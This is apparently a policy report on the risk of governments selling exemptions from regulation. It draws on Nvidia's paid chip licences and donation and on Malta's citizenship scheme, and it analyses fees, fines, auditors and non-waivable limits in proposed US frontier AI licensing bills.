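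Tariffs mostly protect domestic industry, so an undeserved exemption from one costs money. If exemptions from a security restriction were granted in the same way, one could let through the shipment the restriction was meant to stop.

### Nvidia's ballroom donation

Apart from the official charge on its chip sales, Nvidia gave money towards a new ballroom at the White House. *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the company became a contributor in October 2025, and that documents the Washington Post published a year later put its commitment at $25 million. The Post reported that Nvidia had asked to stay anonymous, although Huang had publicly acknowledged the gift at the time without giving the amount.

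The president announced the H200 sales less than two months after that. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang said in a sworn interview that the administration had solicited the donation, which Nvidia made shortly before the government allowed the sales. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has called for an investigation into Nvidia's influence on security decisions.

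Neither man claims proof that the gift bought the licences, and Mesa writes that the available reporting does not establish that the gift influenced any decision. Newsweek asked the White House whether the president would expand on his remarks about Huang, and the press office referred it to a briefing where the president had defended Huang.

The donation may not have mattered much. The government agreed to license the H20 two months before Nvidia donated. Apple also gave $25 million, according to *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple was not asking to sell AI chips to China, though it has plenty of other business with the government. Nvidia's gift was also only about 4 percent of the duty due on a single quarter's sales.

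A company with a pending application might find it hard to refuse when the government deciding that application asks for a donation. The donation is part of the price of an exemption if approval depends on it, and otherwise just badly timed.

Fotak and colleagues could look for a pattern because they had thousands of applications from donors and non-donors. Allowing H200 sales was a single decision, so the evidence would have to come from what people said to each other while making it. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang named the president and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration, and could not recall whether he had deleted text messages with either of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed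 Interview* (2026) lists among its highlights that he routinely deletes his messages. He has promised to keep them from now on.

In a letter to Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm Lutnick used to run, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asked whether the firm's Nvidia shares had affected his decisions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. Lutnick had transferred his stake in the firm to trusts for his adult children. The Commerce Department replied that he had divested and followed his ethics agreement, and Cantor Fitzgerald called the claims inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). The letter doesn't establish whether the shares affected his decisions, and owning shares is different from receiving a payment for a licence.

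Even if every official acted properly, the donation makes it harder to tell what the licences certify. A foreign government that wants to know whether American experts considered the H200 safe must now consider whether the duty or the ballroom donation influenced the decision. A rule barring gifts from companies with pending applications would spare honest officials that suspicion and place little burden on the government.

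### Malta's sale of citizenship

Other countries may rely on a licence they had no part in granting. A Maltese passport is an extreme case, because Maltese citizens are also European Union citizens and can live and work in any member state.

Under a scheme that began in 2020, a foreigner could become a Maltese citizen by paying the state €600,000 after three years of legal residence, or €750,000 after one. Applicants also had to buy or rent a home above a set value and give €10,000 to a charity or similar body. They could meet the residence requirement while spending very little time on the island. Malta collected the money, but the other 26 EU countries also had to admit the new citizens.

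The European Commission sued, and on 29 April 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the scheme was illegal. The Court accepted that each member state decides who its citizens are, but said it must follow EU law in doing so because its decisions bind the other members. Members can accept one another's decisions only if they trust each other, and in the Court's view that trust rests on the special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens. The Court found that Malta had turned that relationship into a commercial transaction by granting nationality in exchange for set payments, and had therefore broken its duty to cooperate sincerely with the other members.

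Malta argued that it was entitled to decide who became a national and that it vetted applicants carefully. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Anthony Collins, had recommended rejecting the Commission's case in October 2024 because he found nothing in EU law that required a genuine link between a person and the state. His objection was serious because the treaties leave nationality to the member states, and the Court had to derive a limit on that power from general principles.

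The ruling goes further than the Delhi experiment would. In Delhi the damage came from skipping the test, so an official who took the money and still tested everyone would have done little harm. The Court did not rest its decision on any harm done by particular buyers. Malta's partners were supposed to be able to rely on a bond between the person and the country, and better vetting would not have saved the scheme because a background check doesn't create that bond.

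A chip licence is supposed to certify that officials have judged a shipment safe enough. Careful screening can support that claim even when the government charges for the licence, so only the Court's reasoning about who bears the consequences applies here. When one country takes the payment and others share the risk, the others have to trust that it would have refused a dangerous buyer who could pay, and they usually can't see the licence file.

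Malta ended the scheme later in 2025 but can still naturalise people for exceptional contributions, including philanthropy, so its officials now have to decide whether a large gift is a merit or a payment.

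## What this implies for licensing frontier AI

A developer seeking approval for an AI model can offer the American government an investment or a share of its revenue, so the officials who review models may soon have to judge such offers as Malta's officials judge gifts. Most of the rules that would govern these offers are still voluntary or in draft.

### Federal and state rules in December 2026

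No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government has so far relied on agreements with the companies.

In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The White House finalised a framework for testing the models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

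SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September. They have since agreed to dates for carrying it out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December auditor requirement just by signing a contract.

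California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one frontier developer's proposal that Congress copy the state measures into federal law and then override the states.

Several bills would give the federal government more power. Democrats, who have backed most of them, take control of Congress in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act.

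| Bill | Latest step | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Independent organisations | Developers need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft text, 2 December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
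| Ban Superintelligence Act | Before Congress | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Developers need a permit to work on "advanced" AI |

Senate leaders are negotiating another bill, which would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers already need something like a licence, and in September the framework for testing their models was still secret. That is a worse starting point than the chip sales had, since export law at least banned licence fees and critics could point to a rule the government had broken.

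The FRONTIER Act carries less of this risk because it gives the government no routine approval to sell. But this also means the government can't protect the public by withholding approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

### Fees that don't depend on the answer

Application fees are the easiest payment to get right. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement each year and pay a fee that covers the cost of running the register. Nobody approves or rejects the statement, so the fee can't buy a favourable decision.

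A licensing system would need fees like those for nuclear reactors. Applicants owe those fees even if they are refused a license, and the fees add up to a total set in advance.

The main objection is that a small developer might pay millions of dollars in fees and still be refused a license. An AI regulator could charge small firms a lower rate, as the nuclear regulator does for advanced reactors. Large developers would have to make up the difference, which they can easily afford.

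Regulators do need the money. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill dropped this budget, along with special pay for technical experts and the wider power to charge fees.

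That seems a false economy. $100 million split equally among the six companies in the September accord is about $17 million each. A regulator that can't afford its own experts has to rely on the companies' evidence, and it may welcome a company's offer to pay for something.

### Fines that a developer could budget for

A developer that expects a small fine can treat it as the price of releasing a model without permission. The July FRONTIER text caps fines for most breaches at $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would instead fine developers that evade federal testing at least $1 million a day, according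 to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The table compares each fine with the revenue of a developer that size.

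| Rule | Status | Fine | Against revenue of $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Up to $1 million per violation | About ten minutes' revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, failing to register | Bill | $10,000 a day | 0.007 percent after a full year |
| FRONTIER Act, most other breaches | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day | 0.7 percent after a full year |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | Bill | Up to $10 million | Less than two hours' revenue |
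| Hawley's bill | Bill | At least $1 million a day | At least 0.7 percent after a full year |
| EU AI Act | Law | Up to 3 percent of turnover | $1.5 billion |

If a new model raised this developer's revenue by 10 percent, or about $14 million a day, a fine of $1 million a day would take about 7 percent of the increase. Even the maximum European fine would equal less than four months of the extra revenue. The costs of running the model would reduce the gain, but probably not by enough for the American fines to deter the developer.

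A flat fine is also badly matched to firms of different sizes. The July FRONTIER text classes a developer as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a year of daily fines would be about seven times its three-year revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to small firms and harder for big ones to ignore.

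The authorities could do more than collect these fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The Ban Superintelligence Act would add prison terms of up to 20 years and ten-year bans from the industry, according to Wilkins. A company can't take on those penalties for its executives. For the largest developers, the court order probably matters more than the fine. If prosecutors never asked for one, those developers could pay $1 million a day and continue breaking the rules.

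### Auditors that developers hire

Both the accord and the July FRONTIER text rely on auditors that the developers pay. Under the FRONTIER bill, a large developer would hire an outside firm each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on what the auditor found. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule about payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

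These rules stop a developer from paying more for a good report, but it can still hire a different auditor next year, which is the pressure that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced. An auditor that earns $5 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years could lose $25 million by displeasing the developer, even if this year's fee is fixed.

The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to use an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor that the government licenses. The assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Officials could order another assessment to check the findings. They would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if the models it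 had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

This gives assessors some reason to be accurate, but the developer would still choose its assessor. A regulator could instead assign assessors at random and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they pick.

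Developers reasonably worry that audits could expose their trade secrets. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* raised this objection to mandatory audits in general, and assigning assessors at random strengthens it, since a developer might get one it doesn't trust. The FRONTIER text would let developers restrict note-taking and require reviewers to work on their premises during the yearly audit. A regulator could also let a developer reject one assessor for a stated reason, as lawyers can reject a juror.

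Using government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would remove the auditor's dependence on its client. But if the Treasury took a share of a model's revenue, the evaluators' employer would have much the same interest in approval as the developer.

### Equity, revenue shares and promised investments

A ban on licence fees would be easy to get around if it covered only cash. A developer could offer to build a data centre in a particular state, give federal agencies free access to its model, or sell the government shares at a discount.

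Equity is probably the most harmful of these, because it gives the government a financial interest in every later decision it makes about the company. Suppose the government owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and refusing to approve its next model would cut the company's value by 5 percent. The refusal would cost the government $5 billion. It would face a similar loss whenever it considered a refusal, long after the officials who made the deal had left.

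The federal government already gains when a developer makes more money, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But a developer owes that tax whether or not it has a model awaiting approval, and it can't offer to pay a higher rate in return for a licence. If Congress wanted the public to share in the profits from AI, it could tax all developers on the same terms and keep the tax out of the licensing decision.

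The standard for approval can also allow payments to influence the decision. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits against risk is sensible for many products, but here a developer could give hospitals or federal agencies free access and argue that this had raised the model's benefits. An assessor would then have to decide how much extra risk the gift justified. An investment in a factory shouldn't count, since it isn't a benefit of the model, but an official who wanted to count it might find a connection.

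A better test would be whether the safeguards meet a fixed standard, with benefits considered only in an emergency. Some useful models would then wait longer for approval. The law could also forbid anyone with a pending application from giving the government money, property, shares or a promise of investment, apart from taxes and the published fee. Companies routinely invest for their own reasons, so the ban should cover offers made in return for approval, not ordinary investment.

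### Limits that nobody may waive

If a regulator has no power to waive a limit, it can't sell exemptions from it, and developers who know this have no reason to wait for one. The clearest current proposal is the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, which would require licences to export certain chips, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Representative Brian Mast offered a detailed House measure with the same purpose, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

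Under Mast's amendment, officials could license less powerful advanced chips for China after a review, but they would have to refuse every application for more powerful ones. The banned group includes chips that reach 21,000 on the government's scale of total processing performance, as well as somewhat weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. Nvidia could still get a licence for the H200, but officials would have to refuse one for its main Blackwell chips, however much it offered to pay.

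A similar core for AI models would have to be short. It might forbid releasing a model that independent testing has shown can escape its developer's control, or one that gives novices substantial help building a biological weapon. Congress would write the limits into law, and the regulator would decide only whether a model had crossed them.

A limit that no one can waive will sometimes block something harmless or useful. During an epidemic, for instance, vaccine researchers might need a biology model that the public shouldn't have. This suggests that the limit should apply to public release, with supervised research allowed separately. An official with a general power to waive the limit could use it for other purposes too.

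Officials might also bypass the core by changing its definitions. The amendment would let them revise the technical line between the two groups of chips, but not until two years after giving Congress a broader AI strategy. They would also have to consult Congress for 30 days and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. This process is slow for a technology that changes so quickly, but a company would find it much harder to buy a committee vote than one official's signature.

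Congress could still repeal the core, just as it removed the fuel economy penalties, and no law can prevent that. But repeal requires a public vote, which is harder to arrange than a quiet waiver.

### Limits on officials' discretion

Mast's amendment would narrow officials' discretion over the less powerful chips without removing it. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify that the sale wouldn't harm national security or the supply of chips to American customers, and that verifiable measures would keep the buyer from supporting the Chinese military. They would have to send Congress the analysis behind each certification. The amendment would also rule out general licences, which let many exporters ship without individual approval.

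These requirements would make selling an exemption harder to justify, since earning revenue isn't a listed justification. But an official who wanted the money could still sign the certifications, so the limits work best alongside a ban on payments.

Certifications would also take time and expert staff, and they could make officials too cautious. Few would willingly certify that an export "will not" help a foreign military, even indirectly. If honest officials refuse to sign and less scrupulous ones don't mind, the requirement could slow safe exports more than risky ones. A certification that the risk is below a stated level would be easier to make truthfully.

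Although limits on the government's power to grant exemptions protect a restriction, limits on its power to impose the restriction can weaken it. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let the government block a model only if, through one of a few listed causes, it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

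### Written reasons, notice and expiry dates

Outsiders lose much less confidence in a government when it can show a good reason for an exemption. The July FRONTIER text would require the Commerce Secretary to give the facts behind any decision to suspend a model in writing, and to state in the order what would justify lifting the suspension. The developer would then know which problem to fix, and anyone with access to the order could check whether the developer had fixed it before the Secretary lifted the suspension.

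An approval needs written reasons at least as much as a suspension does, because approvals are what developers would pay for. The bill also gives emergency powers to the Secretary alone. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who runs the rest of the system, but could overrule them. That saves time in an emergency, but requiring both signatures to lift an order would be safer, because a developer would have to persuade two people.

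Regulators can publish the standard and the argument while keeping the test questions and technical details secret. This responds to the objections that developers will train their models to pass the tests if the criteria are published, and that detailed reasons could show attackers where a model is weak. Similarly, the FRONTIER text lets developers leave sensitive material out of their reports if they describe what is missing and why.

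Notifying the legislature lets someone outside the executive branch object before an exemption takes effect. Mast's amendment would give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice of each proposed chip licence, including the buyer, quantity and conditions. The notice period would be 60 days for licences submitted between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually away. Had this rule been in force, members would have learned about the chips for Tencent and Alibaba before the approvals rather than months later.

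However, notifying Congress is a weak check if the president wants the sale. Congress could stop a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents would usually need two thirds of both chambers. The main benefit would be publicity, and only if the committees were willing to talk. A 30-day wait would also heavily burden ordinary approvals of AI models, so it makes more sense to require it only for exemptions.

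Exemptions should also have expiry dates. A developer with a one-year exemption would have to ask again when the year ended, as Hungary did, and show that it still needed one. But its customers may not want to build a product on a model that could be withdrawn when the exemption ends.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can also lapse. A developer that wants to keep an expiring exemption has to persuade officials to act, but one that wants a restriction to expire only needs them to do nothing, and inaction is easier to buy and harder to detect. Some time limit on emergency orders is fair, because a rushed decision shouldn't last forever. A regulator could meet that concern by holding a full review before the order runs out and keeping the order in force until the review ends.

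### Refunds of unlawful fees

The ban on export licence fees didn't stop the chip sales, partly because the firms that paid didn't want to sue. The BIS License Fee Prohibition Act, which Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in November 2025, would remove the government's reason to charge. It would bar officials from collecting or committing a fee connected with an export licence and require them to return any such fee to the licence holder (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025).

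The mechanism is attractive because it costs almost nothing if the government obeys the law, and a government that expects to return the money gains little by asking for it.

But the refund rule applies only if somebody decides that the payment was a licence fee. The administration moved the chip charge from the licence to an import tariff, and it would presumably say the rule didn't apply. A stronger law would cover any payment that a firm owes only because it sought or used a licence, whatever the government calls it. It would also let competitors or members of the public ask a court to order the refund, since the licence holder might not ask for fear of losing its licence.

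The refund would also leave the licence in place. If the rule had covered Nvidia's duty, the company would have got its money back, and the chips would still be in China. It would have kept, for free, an exemption that officials granted because of the money. A law could address this by suspending the licence until officials who took no part in the bargain had reviewed it. That would give companies a strong reason not to pay, but it would be harsh on a company that the government had pressured into paying.

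Cash is easier to refund than other kinds of payment. A government can sell back shares, but it can't easily return a finished data centre or a year of free access to a model.

### Bonds and insurance

Some payments tied to approval can make a model safer. A regulator could require a developer to post a *bond*, a sum it gets back only if its model causes no serious harm within a set period. Suppose the bond is $1 billion and the developer sees a 10 percent chance of losing it. If a $40 million safeguard would cut that chance to 4 percent, it would reduce the developer's expected loss by $60 million, so the developer would buy it. Without the bond, the developer might not buy the safeguard unless it expected to pay for the harm in some other way.

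The developer's payment under the bond depends on how much danger it creates, so the bond isn't a purchasable exemption. It would become one if the regulator accepted a bigger bond in place of a safety test. Forfeited money should go to the victims, so that the government doesn't profit from a failure it was supposed to prevent.

Insurance works in a similar way if insurers charge careful developers less. Insurers have their own money at risk, which gives them a reason to inspect that an auditor hired by the developer may lack. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would give insurers a risk to price. By contrast, the July FRONTIER text would make assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. The immunity might attract more assessors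 to a new market, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful.

Bonds and insurance don't work well for the worst outcomes. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would cost its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupted the company. Insurers would cap their payouts, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. A start-up may also not have the money for a large bond. Bonds and insurance are therefore most useful for accidents a company could survive, and the limits that nobody may waive should cover the rest.

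### How much flexibility a regulator needs

A rule that officials can't adjust may soon cover the wrong models. The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with half the threshold could do what used to take five times the threshold, and the law wouldn't cover it. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

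The definition of a large developer also has a gap, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as one. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would be exempt from the audits without paying for an exemption, however capable its models were. The earlier draft would also have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from the basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

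The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that rules for individual models may also miss dangers that come from how a system's parts are combined. Powerful systems often combine several models with other software, so a regulator that could assess only one model at a time might approve every part of a dangerous system.

To keep its thresholds from becoming outdated, the Ban Superintelligence Act lets the head of the new department define "advanced" AI and change the definition as the technology develops. But an official who can change the definition freely can also narrow it just enough to exclude one company's model.

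Regulators can have much of the flexibility they need without that danger if they may change a rule for everyone but not for a single firm. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for thresholds is close to this. Officials would have to publish the reasons for their decision at least every two years, and a change would apply to all developers no sooner than 180 days after publication. The procedure would be better if it let officials both raise and lower thresholds, and lower one faster when it had plainly become too high. A company could still lobby for a looser rule, but its rivals would benefit too, so it would have less to gain by paying.

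The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. The right bounds may well differ between companies, so officials would have to negotiate some of them one at a time instead of setting them all by general rule. The written reasons and the ban on payments would be most useful in those negotiations.

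Safeguards also cause delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Emergency powers can partly cover that period, but officials would be using them before most of the system for checking models existed.

### One application under two designs

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue trains a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Safeguards that would prevent this cost $200 million. If the developer builds them during training, it can release the model on time. If it builds them later, it loses $1 billion in profit from the delay. The model will be on sale for about six months before a better one replaces it.

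Under an unsound design, the developer chooses its own auditor, who writes that the safeguards are "broadly adequate". The official has doubts, but there is no published standard for how much protection is enough. The developer offers the government a share of the model's revenue worth $150 million. The official approves the model on grounds of national interest and doesn't explain the decision. If the developer had skipped the application, it would have owed $1 million a day for 180 days, and nobody would have sought a court order.

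In a sound design, the developer pays a nonrefundable fee when it applies for a license. The regulator assigns an assessor and pays it from a common fund. If the assessor finds a problem, it reports it to the regulator and the developer on the same day. The law forbids the release of a model with such a problem and lets nobody waive the ban, so the regulator issues a written refusal that explains what the developer must fix. After the developer builds the safeguards, a second assessor repeats the test. If the regulator then approves the model, it publishes its reasons. If a developer releases a model without approval, the regulator fines it 3 percent of its revenue and obtains an order to withdraw the model.

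| What the developer does | Cost under the unsound design | Cost under the sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the safeguards during training | $200 million | $200 million |
| Applies without them | $150 million | $1.2 billion |
| Releases the model without approval | $180 million | $1.5 billion, plus the lost sales |

Building the safeguards costs the developer more than any other option under the unsound design, but less than any other under the sound one. The developer knows this before it starts training, so under the sound design it would probably build them in time and never be refused.

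This works even if the assessors aren't very good. If they missed the problem half the time, applying without the safeguards would still cost the developer $600 million on average. The developer would build the safeguards as long as it thought the chance of being refused without them was above one in six. But if it expected to buy its way out of a refusal for $150 million, it would save money by leaving them out, even if the assessors caught every problem.
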